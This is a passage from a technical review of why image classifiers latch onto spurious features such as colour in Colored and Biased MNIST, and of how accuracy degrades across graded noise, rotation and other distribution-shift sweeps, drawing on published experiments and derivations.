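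The coupling can widen the gap even if the model doesn't change. A classifier that always uses color scores 1 − p_train in training and p_train at test, so its gap grows from 0 to 96 points over this sweep. The paper describes ERM's gap as growing exponentially and attributes the growth to increasing reliance on color. But part of that growth would occur in any model with a fixed dependence on color, and a gap that cannot exceed 100 points can't keep growing exponentially. Holding p_test fixed during the sweep would remove the problem.

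### Moving the switch by changing the label noise

If the switch occurs at the label-noise rate, changing that rate should move it. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the label noise while keeping the flip rates of the two training environments fixed. With a pooled p_train of 0.15, the ideal learner should use shape when label noise is below 0.15 and color when it is above. They found that ERM learned shape and performed well at noise rates below 0.1, and learned color at rates above 0.2. Between 0.1 and 0.2, color is the better predictor in one training environment and shape in the other. The results place the switch somewhere in this range, which includes the predicted 0.15, but don't locate it precisely.

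*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) uses a version with 20% label noise, which raises the shape term from 1.10 to 1.39. Its ERM model scores 88.4%, 55.0% and 21.7% at test flip rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. All three scores fit a network that follows shape in about one in six cases where shape and color disagree, compared with roughly one in ten or fewer in the runs with 25% noise. Other differences between the experiments may contribute, but a network that switches gradually would be expected to follow shape more often as the shape term gets closer to the color term.

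With clean labels, shape is always right and its log-odds are infinite, so the derivation predicts that no color correlation short of 100% should matter. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* includes a test case in which color agrees with the label in 85% of training images, as in the pooled 2019 data, and in 15% of test images. Ordinary backpropagation reached 82.8% accuracy on this reversed test set, averaged over eight runs.

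A pure color classifier would have scored 15%. Even if the networks classified every aligned image correctly, they must also have classified about 80% of the conflicting ones correctly. A similar calculation for the 2019 networks, based on their 17.1% accuracy, gives at most 19%. Besides label noise, the two experiments differ in their training environments and test flip rates (0.85 and 0.9), but none of these other known differences looks large enough to explain the gap. The 2019 collapse therefore depends on the noisy labels at least as much as on the strength of the color correlation.

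The clean-label networks still fall 17 points short of the ideal learner's 100%. Accuracy was 91.2% when the researchers removed the color from the images, so about half of the shortfall seems to come from misread digits. The rest probably comes from the networks following color when a digit is unclear. In this training set, a network does best to follow color whenever shape alone gives it less than 85% confidence. So a network that reads digits imperfectly can lose accuracy by using color, even when the true shape is fully reliable.

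The derivation also leaves out how hard each feature is to learn. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) compares four versions of Colored MNIST, which vary whether shape or color is invariant and which of the two predicts better in training. An ideal learner would rely on whichever feature predicts better, so ERM should succeed in the two versions where that feature is the invariant one. In the experiments, ERM instead did well when the invariant feature was color, which is simpler than shape. If networks favor color because it is easier to learn, they may start to depend on it at a p_train above 0.25, where shape is still the better predictor.

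## Why trained networks collapse even when shape is fully reliable

When labels are clean, the ideal learner from the previous section classifies by shape whenever the color correlation is below 100%, but trained networks can still fail completely. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest example, a ten-class dataset called Biased MNIST. Each digit has its own background color. A training image gets that color with a fixed probability, from 99% to 99.9%, and otherwise gets one of the other nine. Test images have random background colors, so only about one in ten has the color that matches its digit.

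Bahng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network at four settings. The table converts each setting to p_train and to the expected number of conflicting images among MNIST's 60,000 training images. The ± figures are standard errors over three runs.

| p_train | Conflicting training images | Accuracy with random colors (%) | Implied accuracy on conflicting images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 | 89.1 ± 0.1 | 87.9 |
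| 0.005 | 300 | 72.1 ± 1.9 | 69.0 |
| 0.003 | 180 | 33.4 ± 12.1 | 26.0 |
| 0.001 | 60 | 10.4 ± 0.5 | 0.4 |

The last column is calculated from the straight-line identity, assuming that the network classifies every aligned image correctly. This assumption seems safe because accuracy on data like the training data was 100% at all four settings. Nam and colleagues measured accuracy on conflicting images directly in their similar ten-class dataset, and accuracy on aligned images works out to at least 99.7% from their figures.

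At p_train = 0.003, the network misclassifies about three quarters of the conflicting images, but these images are so rare that the errors lower held-out accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Even with only 180 conflicting images, the training data contains enough evidence about shape to avoid the collapse, but ordinary training fails to use it. Bahng and colleagues also tested RUBi, a method that changes the training loss according to the predictions of a color-reading network. It reached 90.4% with 300 conflicting images, where ordinary training reached 72.1%. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, includes a method that scores 97.3% with 180.

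### Color is easier to learn than shape

Shape is the more reliable feature at every setting, so color must have some other advantage. Hermann and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, or how readily a network can pick it up. A background color covers much of the image and is visible in a single pixel, while a digit's shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels.

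Bahng and colleagues trained a second network whose filters were one pixel wide, so it could read color but almost nothing about shape. It scored 100% on data like the training data and 10.0% with random colors at all four settings. Even a very limited network can therefore do almost perfectly in training by learning color alone.

Nam and colleagues ran a more direct test by swapping the roles of color and digit. When the digit was the label, aligning color with it in 99% of the training images lowered accuracy by 46 points. When color was the label, accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 100% after training on unbiased data. The correlation was equally strong in both cases, but it lowered accuracy substantially only when the digit was the label. They found the same asymmetry in photographs whose type of corruption, such as blur or noise, correlates with the object shown. Accuracy fell from 80.0%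 to 22.7% for networks that had to name the object, but only from 99.6% to 98.3% for networks that had to name the corruption.

This tendency to learn simple features first is usually called simplicity bias, though researchers define "simple" in different ways. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, list several definitions, including the number of straight segments needed to separate the classes along a feature. They themselves measure simplicity by how long gradient-based training takes to learn the feature. This is close to what matters here, but it makes a feature's simplicity depend partly on the network and the training method.

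Nam and colleagues' training curves also show that the network learns color first. The loss on aligned images quickly falls to nearly zero, while the loss on conflicting images rises at first and starts to fall only once the network has almost fully learned the aligned images.

### How learning color slows the learning of shape

Learning color first is harmful mainly because it slows the learning of shape. The training signal comes from errors, and using color removes most of them.

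In a two-class problem with the usual logistic loss, each image pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. An untrained network gives each label 50%, so every image has a push of 0.5. Now suppose the network has learned color and nothing else. Its best prediction gives probability 1 − p_train to the label that color suggests. An aligned image then has a push of only p_train, and a conflicting image has a push of 1 − p_train. The average push toward learning shape is

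(1 − p_train) × p_train + p_train × (1 − p_train) = 2 × p_train × (1 − p_train).

Dividing by the original 0.5 gives a slowdown factor of 4 × p_train × (1 − p_train). Qiu and colleagues derive this factor for a two-layer network, assuming that one part has already reached the best color-only prediction and that the rest still outputs about zero. This loss of training signal to an easier feature is called gradient starvation.

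The same calculation for ten classes gives a factor of about 2.2 × p_train when p_train is small. In Biased MNIST, the signal for shape would be about 45 times weaker than normal with 600 conflicting images, 90 times weaker with 300, 150 times weaker with 180 and 450 times weaker with 60. These figures are only a rough guide to training time, because Bahng and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient and so may offset part of the slowdown. They also cut the learning rate tenfold every 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and stopped after 80, so the network may never learn a feature that it picks up too slowly.

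About half of the remaining signal comes from the conflicting images, even when they are only one in a thousand. How much the network learns about shape therefore depends heavily on how it handles those few images.

### Memorizing the exceptions

A large network can memorize the conflicting images individually instead of using shape to fit them, as Sagawa and colleagues and Nagarajan and colleagues both pointed out in 2020. After that, those images no longer produce errors, and nothing in the training data keeps the network from relying more on color.

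A small linear model shows how this trade-off works. Suppose each image has a color signal of strength a, a weaker shape signal of strength b that is always right, and a pattern of strength m that no other image shares. Assume that training finds the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1 in favor of its correct label, which is a common approximation to what gradient descent does.

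Let color supply a portion x of the margin on aligned images, and let shape supply the remaining 1 − x. On a conflicting image, color counts against the right answer, so the two features together give only 1 − 2x. The classifier has to make up the missing 2x by memorizing that image's private pattern. With K conflicting images, the total squared weight is

x²/a² + (1 − x)²/b² + K × (2x)²/m².

The smallest total occurs at

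x = (1/b²) / (1/a² + 1/b² + 4K/m²).

A new conflicting image has no memorized pattern to help, so the classifier gets it right only if shape outweighs color, which requires x to be below one half. That happens when

K > (m²/4) × (1/b² − 1/a²).

With a = 1, b = 0.1 and m = 2, chosen only for illustration, the threshold is 99 conflicting images. When there are 60 such images, color supplies 62% of the margin, so the classifier gets every new conflicting image wrong. When there are 180, color supplies 36%, so the classifier gets every new one right. It fits all the training data in both cases.

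The threshold rises when color is more available relative to shape and when individual images are easier to memorize. It depends on the number of conflicting images, whereas the slowdown factor depends on their share of the data. Biased MNIST always has 60,000 training images, so its sweep lowers the number and the share together and can't be used to separate the two explanations. Doubling the aligned images while keeping the same conflicting ones would help, because it would roughly halve the share without changing the number.

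The previous section made a similar argument about small weights, but there the noisy labels left more images to memorize under the shape rule than under the color rule. With clean labels, the shape rule leaves none to memorize. The network relies on color here only because the color rule needs much smaller weights than the shape rule, even after adding the weights needed to memorize the exceptions.

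### When the gradient for the spurious feature is larger

To study learning speed without memorization, Qiu and colleagues gave their networks new examples at every step. Each example is a string of bits with values +1 and −1. The label is the product, or parity, of one set of bits, and the spurious feature is the parity of a smaller set. Each additional bit makes a parity much harder for a network to learn, so the experimenters can set the difficulty of each feature by choosing its number of bits, and can set the correlation between the features separately.

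They compare the gradients at the start of training, before the network has learned anything. The gradient toward the spurious bits is proportional to ½ − p_train, because a feature that agrees with the label only half the time gives no signal. It also shrinks by roughly the square root of the input length for each bit in the parity. Writing G_s and G_c for the sizes of the two signals at full correlation, the spurious gradient is larger when

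p_train < ½ × (1 − G_c/G_s).

With 100 input bits and a spurious parity two bits shorter than the true one, G_c/G_s is about 1/100, ignoring constant factors. The spurious gradient then dominates whenever p_train is below about 0.495, so agreement just over 50% would be enough. Many of the experiments used parities of 4 and 10 bits, for which the threshold is even closer to 50%.

This threshold determines which feature the network learns first. It cannot explain why accuracy on Biased MNIST collapses only when agreement exceeds 99%, because the spurious feature already has the larger initial gradient at much lower agreement.

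Qiu and colleagues also observed a threshold in training time. They counted the epochs a network needed to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the true feature on balanced data, or 97.5% accuracy. As the spurious correlation grew, the count hardly changed at first, then rose suddenly. They suggest that it rose both because the initial gradients cross and because the spurious feature is hard to unlearn. But the slowdown factor alone gives a similarly shaped curve. If training time is inversely proportional to the gradient, it should increase as follows.

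| Agreement between spurious feature and label | Expected training time, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.04 |
| 80% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 5.3 |
| 99% | 25 |
| 99.9% | 250 |

These values follow a smooth formula, but on an ordinary plot they would look flat and then rise steeply. A separate mechanism may therefore not be needed to explain the observed threshold.

At 99% agreement, the networks eventually learned the true feature perfectly when given unlimited data, so the spurious feature only delayed learning. In experiments with limited data, slower learning of the true feature was associated with worse final performance. Spurious features nearly as complex as the true one also slowed learning, so color could slow the learning of shape without being much simpler than shape.

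The theory behind these results is incomplete. The result on initial gradients holds for a suitable set of neurons, and the guarantee that the network learns the spurious feature requires training the layers one at a time. The slowdown factor assumes a division of the network that Qiu and colleagues observed in experiments but did not prove.

### A proof for two-layer networks

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) removes several of these restrictions for one simple task. The input is again a string of d bits. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two bits, so it depends on whether they are equal, and neither bit alone is informative. There is no label noise, so the XOR always gives the correct label. The third bit disagrees with the label in a share p_train of examples. The network has two layers, and ordinary stochastic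 gradient descent trains both at once, using new examples at every step.

The proof follows the weights through training:

1. In a very short opening stage, the weights on the third bit take on the signs that make it useful for predicting the label.
2. These weights then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR grow at a comparable percentage rate, but the third bit has a head start of about the square root of d. Soon the third bit decides nearly every prediction.
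3. For most of the remaining training, the network is confidently right on aligned examples and about equally confidently wrong on conflicting ones. The aligned examples produce almost no error, and the weights for XOR hardly grow.

The theorem concerns a network trained for long enough that it would have learned XOR if the third bit were uninformative. As d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones. Accuracy on conflicting examples can therefore approach zero even with perfectly reliable labels, unlimited data and no memorization.

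The most important assumption is that p_train shrinks faster than 1/log d as the input length d grows. The proof also requires a small learning rate, small initial weights, very large batches and a network that is neither too narrow nor too wide. The condition on p_train describes a rate of decrease, so it doesn't give a cutoff for any particular dataset. For MNIST's 784 pixels, 1/log d is 0.15, but collapse need not begin there.

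LaBonte and Muthukumar need the condition only for the last stage. While the third bit dominates, its weights stop growing when the network's confidence reaches log((1 − p_train)/p_train), the correct log-odds when predicting from color alone. If p_train shrinks quickly enough, training ends before the network reaches that confidence. If p_train stays constant, the weights grow past this point and then start to shrink, which could let XOR catch up.

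They have no full proof for constant p_train, but simulations with 100 bits support this picture. In a run with p_train = 0.1, the third bit kept XOR suppressed. At larger values of p_train, several neurons picked up XOR after about 500 steps. They also analyze an idealized version with a single neuron, in which the XOR weight grows at the rate

2 × p_train × (1 − p_train) × log((1 − p_train)/p_train).

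Lowering p_train from 0.01 to 0.001 makes this rate about 6.6 times smaller. But the rate stays above zero for any p_train between 0 and 0.5, so in the idealized model XOR always overtakes the third bit eventually.

### Is shape missing from the network or only outweighed?

A network that fails on conflicting images might never have learned shape, or might have learned it but relied on it too little. De Moura Matos and colleagues provide evidence on this from Biased MNIST. They trained the architecture Bahng and colleagues used, froze its weights, and searched for filters they could remove to make the network depend less on color.

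With 180 conflicting training images, the full network scored 66.1% on random colors and the pruned one scored 90.8%. The original weights must already have contained good shape detectors, which the rest of the network had outweighed. Choosing the best pruned network on unbiased validation data accounts for part of the gain, but the score was still 88.3% without it.

With 60 conflicting images, the full network scored 10.0%, and pruning raised this only to 15.7%. Shape detectors seem to be largely absent at this setting. The search might have failed because it relies on giving extra weight to the few conflicting images, but another pruning method that used unbiased training data reached only 19.9%. Training the pruned network further, with extra weight on the conflicting images, raised its score to 60.5%, so even 60 such images contain a good deal of usable information.

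The bit-string experiments help explain why pruning can work. Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons learned the spurious feature and the true feature. The neurons for the spurious feature usually remained after the network learned the true feature, especially when the correlation was strong. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data improved accuracy, mainly by reducing the weights on those neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division in their XOR simulations.

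In Biased MNIST, accuracy thus seems to fall in two stages. As conflicting images become rarer, the network at first still learns shape but relies more on color. When accuracy is near its lowest, the network has hardly learned shape at all.

### What moves the collapse

The correlation at which accuracy collapses depends strongly on how the network is trained. The table compares percentage accuracy on conflicting images across three sweeps. The first two columns of results are derived as before, while Nam and colleagues measured theirs directly. The numbers of conflicting images are based on an assumed training set of 60,000 images in each case.

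| Conflicting training images | Bahng and colleagues | De Moura Matos and colleagues | Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | – | – | 75.2 |
| 1,200 | – | – | 58.1 |
| 600 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 44.8 |
| 300 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 28.2 |
| 180 | 26.0 | 62.3 | – |
| 60 | 0.4 | 0.0 | – |

The two Biased MNIST sweeps use the same architecture and nearly agree at 600, 300 and 60 conflicting images, but they differ by 36 points at 180. De Moura Matos and colleagues replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent and used batches of 100 images instead of the 256 used by Bahng and colleagues. They also trained for 100 epochs with 180 conflicting images, making roughly three times as many weight updates. If slow learning causes the collapse, longer training should postpone it, and this result fits that prediction. But because several settings changed together, the extra updates may not explain the difference.

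Their own sweep also changes the training schedule partway through. At 600 and 300 conflicting images, the networks trained for 80 epochs and the first cut in the learning rate came at epoch 40. At 180 and 60, training lasted 100 epochs with the first cut at epoch 80. The score at 180 thus benefits from twice as long at the full learning rate, so the curve's apparent resistance down to that point may partly come from the schedule. (Anyone reusing their comparison table should also note that it lists RUBi's scores for 300 and 180 conflicting images in the reverse of the original order, probably by mistake.)

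Nam and colleagues found much lower accuracy with 600 and 300 conflicting images. Their network was a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutional filters to help it recognize shapes. Their dataset also colors the digit instead of the background and varies each color slightly. Any of these differences could have contributed to the lower accuracy.

In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) added colored borders to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on photographs without borders. They varied both how often the border color matched the class and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. With weight decay fixed at 0.1, accuracy was 78.2% when 50% of training images had the border color of their class, 74.8% at 80%, 58.5% at 95% and 10.2% at 100%.

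The last figure is for the limiting case, where border and object fit the training data equally well, so a fall to chance is unsurprising. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which leaves about 2,500 conflicting ones at 95% agreement and none at 100%. The sweep has no setting between 95% and 100%, the range where the whole collapse in Biased MNIST occurs. Removing the border also makes the test images unlike anything in training, so some of the errors may not be due to a misleading color.

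The effect of weight decay is less clear. At 95% agreement, a small convolutional network scored 58–69% with weak decay, 55–58% with intermediate decay and 26–44% with strong decay. A larger network without normalization layers did best at the intermediate setting, scoring 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5% at decay values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. Truong and Truong explain such results by a gradual move from shortcut solutions with large weights to better solutions with small ones. Their theory is hard to rely on because they describe the shortcut as having the larger weights in one part of the paper and the smaller weights in another. Its prediction of how the delay depends on weight decay also failed on these images.

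The choice of normalization layers made a bigger difference. With the correlation and weight decay fixed, the larger network scored 50.5% with group normalization, 69.8% with none and 78.1% with batch normalization. Each score comes from a single run. There are no matching results from training without the color correlation, so the network with batch normalization may simply be better at recognizing objects.

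OOD accuracy also depends on sample size. In the Colored MNIST experiments of *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ordinary training gained 21 points of OOD accuracy between 500 and 2,000 images, and 19.5 of those points came from the first doubling. With 500 images, a network that received colored images but was trained to suppress color information scored 74.5%, 7.5 points below the grayscale control. Ordinary training was 13 points below the control, so suppressing color closed less than half of the gap.

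Worst-group accuracy kept improving for longer, from 60% with 1,000 images to 76% with 5,000. Adding images at the same flip rates raises the number of conflicting images but not their share. The slowdown factor would therefore be the same at every sample size, so the improvement fits the memorization account better. However, the network also learns more about shape from a larger dataset and usually receives more weight updates.

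### A jump or a steep slope?

On a plot with four points, a sudden jump and a steep but continuous decline can look identical. A discontinuity would remain no matter how closely the settings were spaced. None of these sweeps has enough points to show a discontinuity.

The results are easier to compare when the number of conflicting images is plotted on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so that each halving covers the same distance. In Nam and colleagues' results, accuracy on conflicting images falls by about 13 points per halving over the first two intervals and 17 over the third, a gradual decline with no sign of a threshold. In Bahng and colleagues' results, accuracy falls by 19 points from 600 images to 300, and then at a rate of 58 points per halving between 300 and 180. In the later sweep by De Moura Matos and colleagues, accuracy falls at only about 14 points per halving over that same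 interval, and the steep decline comes somewhere between 180 and 60. There could be an abrupt drop within either steep interval, but its position would then depend on the training setup as well as the data.

The theory supports both gradual and abrupt changes, depending on what is measured. In the linear model above, the weights change smoothly with the number of conflicting images, but accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% because every image has exactly the same shape signal. Real digits vary in clarity, so their accuracy would change more gradually. The gradient calculations predict that training time grows smoothly as p_train falls. If training length is fixed, accuracy can still drop steeply, because a small decrease in p_train can push the time needed to learn shape past the end of training.

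The "phase transitions" that LaBonte and Muthukumar describe are stages within one training run, and their theorem doesn't show that accuracy jumps at some critical correlation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* describes a phase transition in the number of samples. In its mathematical model, no method can reliably find the stable features with fewer than half the critical number of samples, and the error of a suitable method shrinks steadily above twice that number. The theorem doesn't cover the range between, so it doesn't prove a jump either. In the paper's experiments, the change was sharp on synthetic data and smoother on Colored MNIST.

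The best hint of a jump is the scatter in Bahng and colleagues' results with 180 conflicting images. A standard error of 12.1 over three runs means a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with about 3 points or less at the other settings. Some runs may have learned shape while others did not, in which case the average of 33.4% describes a typical run poorly. A steep slope could also produce this scatter by magnifying small differences between runs. The individual accuracies would help distinguish these cases, but the published results include only the mean and standard error. When De Moura Matos and colleagues repeated the setting with longer training, the variation was only ±1.7 points.

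## Sweeps of noise, rotation and other kinds of shift

When a sweep adds noise to the test images or rotates them, a fixed model's accuracy can drop suddenly. Changing the color flip rate only changes the mix of two kinds of image, so accuracy changes linearly. Noise changes every test image, so the model can classify the same handwritten 7 correctly at one noise level and incorrectly at the next.

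Suppose each image has a tolerance, the noise level at which the model starts to misclassify it. If the model keeps misclassifying each image at all higher levels, accuracy at any level is the share of images whose tolerance is above that level. Accuracy falls steeply where many images have similar tolerances, so a model can keep nearly all of its accuracy over several levels and lose most of it over the next two or three.

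ImageNet-C, a graded test set that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies corruptions such as noise and blur to photographs at five severity levels. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (2023), Li, Hong and colleagues object that Hendrycks and Dietterich did not analyze the individual levels, and that an aggregate score can mislead. For example, a model that scores 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% at the five levels averages 60%, and so does one that scores 90%, 88%, 85%, 25% and 12%. The second model is better up to level 3 and far worse after that.

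### Ten levels of noise on MNIST

Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits at ten levels. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the standard deviation of the noise rises in equal steps from 0.08 at level 1 to 0.8 at level 10. Every test set contains the same 10,000 digits, so differences between levels come from the noise alone.

They trained only on clean images (level 0) and level 1, using ERM and more than 20 methods designed to improve OOD accuracy. They ran each method 20 times with different starting weights and settings. The table gives percentage accuracy for six of the methods, averaged over the three runs that scored best at level 4. The small network has about 0.37 million parameters and ResNet-50 has about 25 million.

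| Method | Small network: level 4 | 5 | 6 | ResNet-50: level 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| IRM | 78.7 | 57.6 | 38.0 | 95.7 | 82.4 | 56.6 |
| VREx (a form of REx) | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |

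The small ERM network loses 30 points of accuracy between levels 4 and 5 and another 21 by level 6. ResNet-50 loses 13 points and then 29, so the steep drop seems to come about one level later for the larger network. VREx on ResNet-50 has the largest relative loss, losing half of its level-4 accuracy by level 5 and 73% of it by level 6.

To see what the networks relied on, Li and colleagues used GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. They compared ERM, the worst method at level 10, with CAD, the best. The ERM model relied on small local details, while the CAD model relied more on the digit's overall structure. Noise easily corrupts small details, which would explain why ERM does well at mild levels and then collapses. However, the evidence is a handful of example images from two models.

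A network trained on nearly black backgrounds could fail partly because the noise makes the background brighter, and not only because detail is lost. Li and colleagues clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, which removes the negative half of the noise on a black background. The background therefore gets brighter as the noise grows, by about 0.16 on average at level 5.

The same pattern appeared in a more realistic dataset, a version of CIFAR-10 with darker photographs and more of the grainy noise cameras produce in dim light. Training on more noise levels reduced the differences between the best models for mild noise and those for strong noise, but only slowly. It also reduced the advantage of the specialized methods over ERM.

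### How much of the drop comes from choosing models at level 4?

Choosing the best runs at level 4 could exaggerate the drop, because a run might score well there partly by luck, which would not carry over to level 5. Li and colleagues also report results for runs chosen at other levels, so readers can check this for the small ERM network.

| Level at which runs were chosen | Accuracy at level 4 (%) | Level 5 | Level 6 | Drop from 4 to 5 (points) |
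|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 48.4 | 22.0 | 12.9 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 64.9 | 33.8 | 17.1 | 31.1 |
| 4 | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 30.1 |

The drop is about the same size however the runs are chosen, so selection at level 4 explains very little of it. Chance variation in the test images could not explain much either, because the standard error of an accuracy near 78% on 10,000 images is only 0.4 points.

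The level at which accuracy collapses depends on how the runs are chosen. Runs chosen on clean images score 97.3% at level 2, 82.7% at level 3, 48.4% at level 4 and 22.0% at level 5. The last two scores are close to what runs chosen at level 4 score one level later. Someone without labeled images at level 4 could not choose runs by their accuracy there, so the main results probably overstate how much noise an ERM network can tolerate.

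Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at one level may reveal very little about robustness at other levels. Their results support this for a model's accuracy, but less so for the ranking of methods. They list nine methods at levels 4 to 6, and the ranking at level 4 is similar to the ranking at level 6, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the small network and about 0.8 for ResNet-50. Changing the network alters the ranking much more than adding noise does. At level 4, the correlation between the two networks' rankings is about −0.5, and VREx goes from third place to last.

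Individual runs are harder to predict than methods. The standard deviation across the three ResNet-50 runs chosen for ERM rises from 0.3 points at level 4 to 14.6 points at level 6.

### Training on strong shifts and testing on mild ones

A developer might train a network on the worst conditions and assume that it will also handle milder ones. Li and colleagues tested this assumption by training ERM networks on clean images plus images from one shifted level. For Gaussian noise, networks trained on strong noise were generally also more robust to weaker noise.

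A rotated version of MNIST turns the test digits by up to 80 degrees in steps of 10. Training networks on both upright and steeply rotated digits did not reliably make them robust at the angles in between. At the smallest angles, these networks could do worse than networks trained only on upright digits.

With the low-light photographs, training on clean images and level 5 also worked at the milder levels, but training on clean images and level 10 left accuracy at milder levels significantly worse and also lowered accuracy on clean photographs.

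One likely reason is that what a network learns from a strong shift does not always apply to milder ones. The features of a digit that survive strong noise are also present under weak noise. But a digit turned by 40 degrees may resemble neither an upright digit nor one turned by 80 degrees, and a network can learn the upright and 80-degree digits as separate sets of shapes. This can't be the whole explanation, because preliminary experiments with impulse noise, another kind of pixel noise, gave a pattern like that of the low-light photographs.

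### Pretrained models and unfamiliar shifts

Li and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on a very large collection of images with text. They used linear probing, which leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on its output. On clean digits, CLIP was as accurate as a network trained from scratch. At the mildest noise level, CLIP with the ResNet-50 architecture fell more than 40 points behind the network trained from scratch.

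They suspect that Gaussian noise is rare in the images CLIP trained on. The results for rotation, which is more common in photographs, fit this idea. Pretrained networks were only slightly worse than networks trained from scratch at small and moderate angles, and much better at large ones. However, the comparison changes both the pretraining and how much of the network is fitted to handwritten digits. Training from scratch adjusts all the weights, while linear probing adjusts only the last layer.

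Adding mildly noisy images to the linear classifier's training data sometimes made it much more robust. The clearest example is a network pretrained on ImageNet and tested on noisy digits. The rest of the network stayed the same, so its output must already have contained useful information about noisy digits that the classifier trained on clean digits did not use.

On photographs of 15 kinds of bird, networks pretrained on ImageNet were more robust than CLIP to noise and low resolution, and the gap widened as the shift grew. The photographs come from ImageNet, which gave the ImageNet networks an advantage that had little to do with how they handle shifts in general.

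### What makes one shift more severe than another

Li and colleagues require only that a severity scale be ordered, so that a higher number means a stronger shift of the same type. Such a scale can show that accuracy falls between levels 4 and 5, but not that it falls suddenly, because the steepness of the decline depends on how the levels are spaced. Between levels 4 and 5, the standard deviation of the noise rises by 25% and its variance by 56%. Whether this is a slight increase is a matter of judgment, and adding ten levels between the two would make the same decline look gradual. An ordering also can't be used to compare different types of shift, such as level 5 noise and level 5 blur.

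A statistical distance between training and test data would provide a common unit. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, build one from optimal transport, which measures the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into another. They divide a shift into covariate shift, which is the transport distance between the training and test inputs, and concept shift, which is a change in how labels depend on inputs.

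Earlier definitions of concept shift compare the labels for the same input in training and at test. This breaks down when an input occurs in only one of the datasets, which is normal for noise sweeps because clean training data contain no heavily noisy images. Chen and Xia instead use the transport plan to pair each training input with test inputs that are mostly nearby. They then compare the label distributions within each pair and average the differences. Their result bounds the error of a model on the test distribution:

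test error ≤ training error + a × covariate shift + b × concept shift.

Here "training error" is the average loss on the training distribution, a is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the input changes, and b is the fastest rate at which it can change as the label changes. The bound requires a loss that changes smoothly, so it does not generally cover accuracy, which jumps when an image crosses a decision boundary. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large distance allows a large rise in error but does not imply one, and a can be very large for a neural network.

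In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested whether distance predicts harm in practice. They used Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two pretrained models that forecast a series of numbers from its recent history. Without further training, the models forecast road-traffic readings from three sensor networks. In each network, the authors examined three shifts: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from one set of sensors to another. They measured severity mainly by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the optimal-transport distance between the raw readings. The table gives the results for one network, LargeST-SD.

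| Shift in LargeST-SD | Wasserstein-1 distance | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| To other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
| Peak to off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

The smallest measured shift does the most damage, and performance improves most under the largest. Across all nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and damage is −0.47. Two other measures, the difference in means and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions), also correlate negatively with damage. None of these correlations is statistically significant.

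This is partly because both models standardize their input. They subtract the average of the recent readings, divide by the standard deviation, make a forecast and then reverse the first two steps. If every reading rises by 100 vehicles, the forecast also rises by 100 and the error stays the same, although the Wasserstein-1 distance is 100. Bishi and colleagues prove this for any forecaster of this form and confirm it, apart from small rounding errors, in the released models.

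Standardization does not fully explain the negative correlation between distance and damage, which was still −0.56 when Bishi and colleagues computed the Wasserstein-1 distance on standardized data. Off-peak traffic is also easier to forecast. To allow for this, they compared each model with a simple forecast from historical averages, much as the grayscale control separates a hard dataset from a harmful shortcut. The correlation then became +0.02, so easier traffic seems to explain the negative relationship, but correcting for it does not produce a positive one.

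With only nine shifts, the original data cannot rule out a modest positive correlation of about 0.3. Bishi and colleagues also cite a study that found correlations above 0.60 when comparing separate datasets, whereas their own evidence covers only shifts within a traffic dataset, tested on two models. The increase in error on weekends is also less certain for TimesFM than for Chronos-2. When they resampled whole days, the interval for TimesFM's change in error ran from −2% to +20%.

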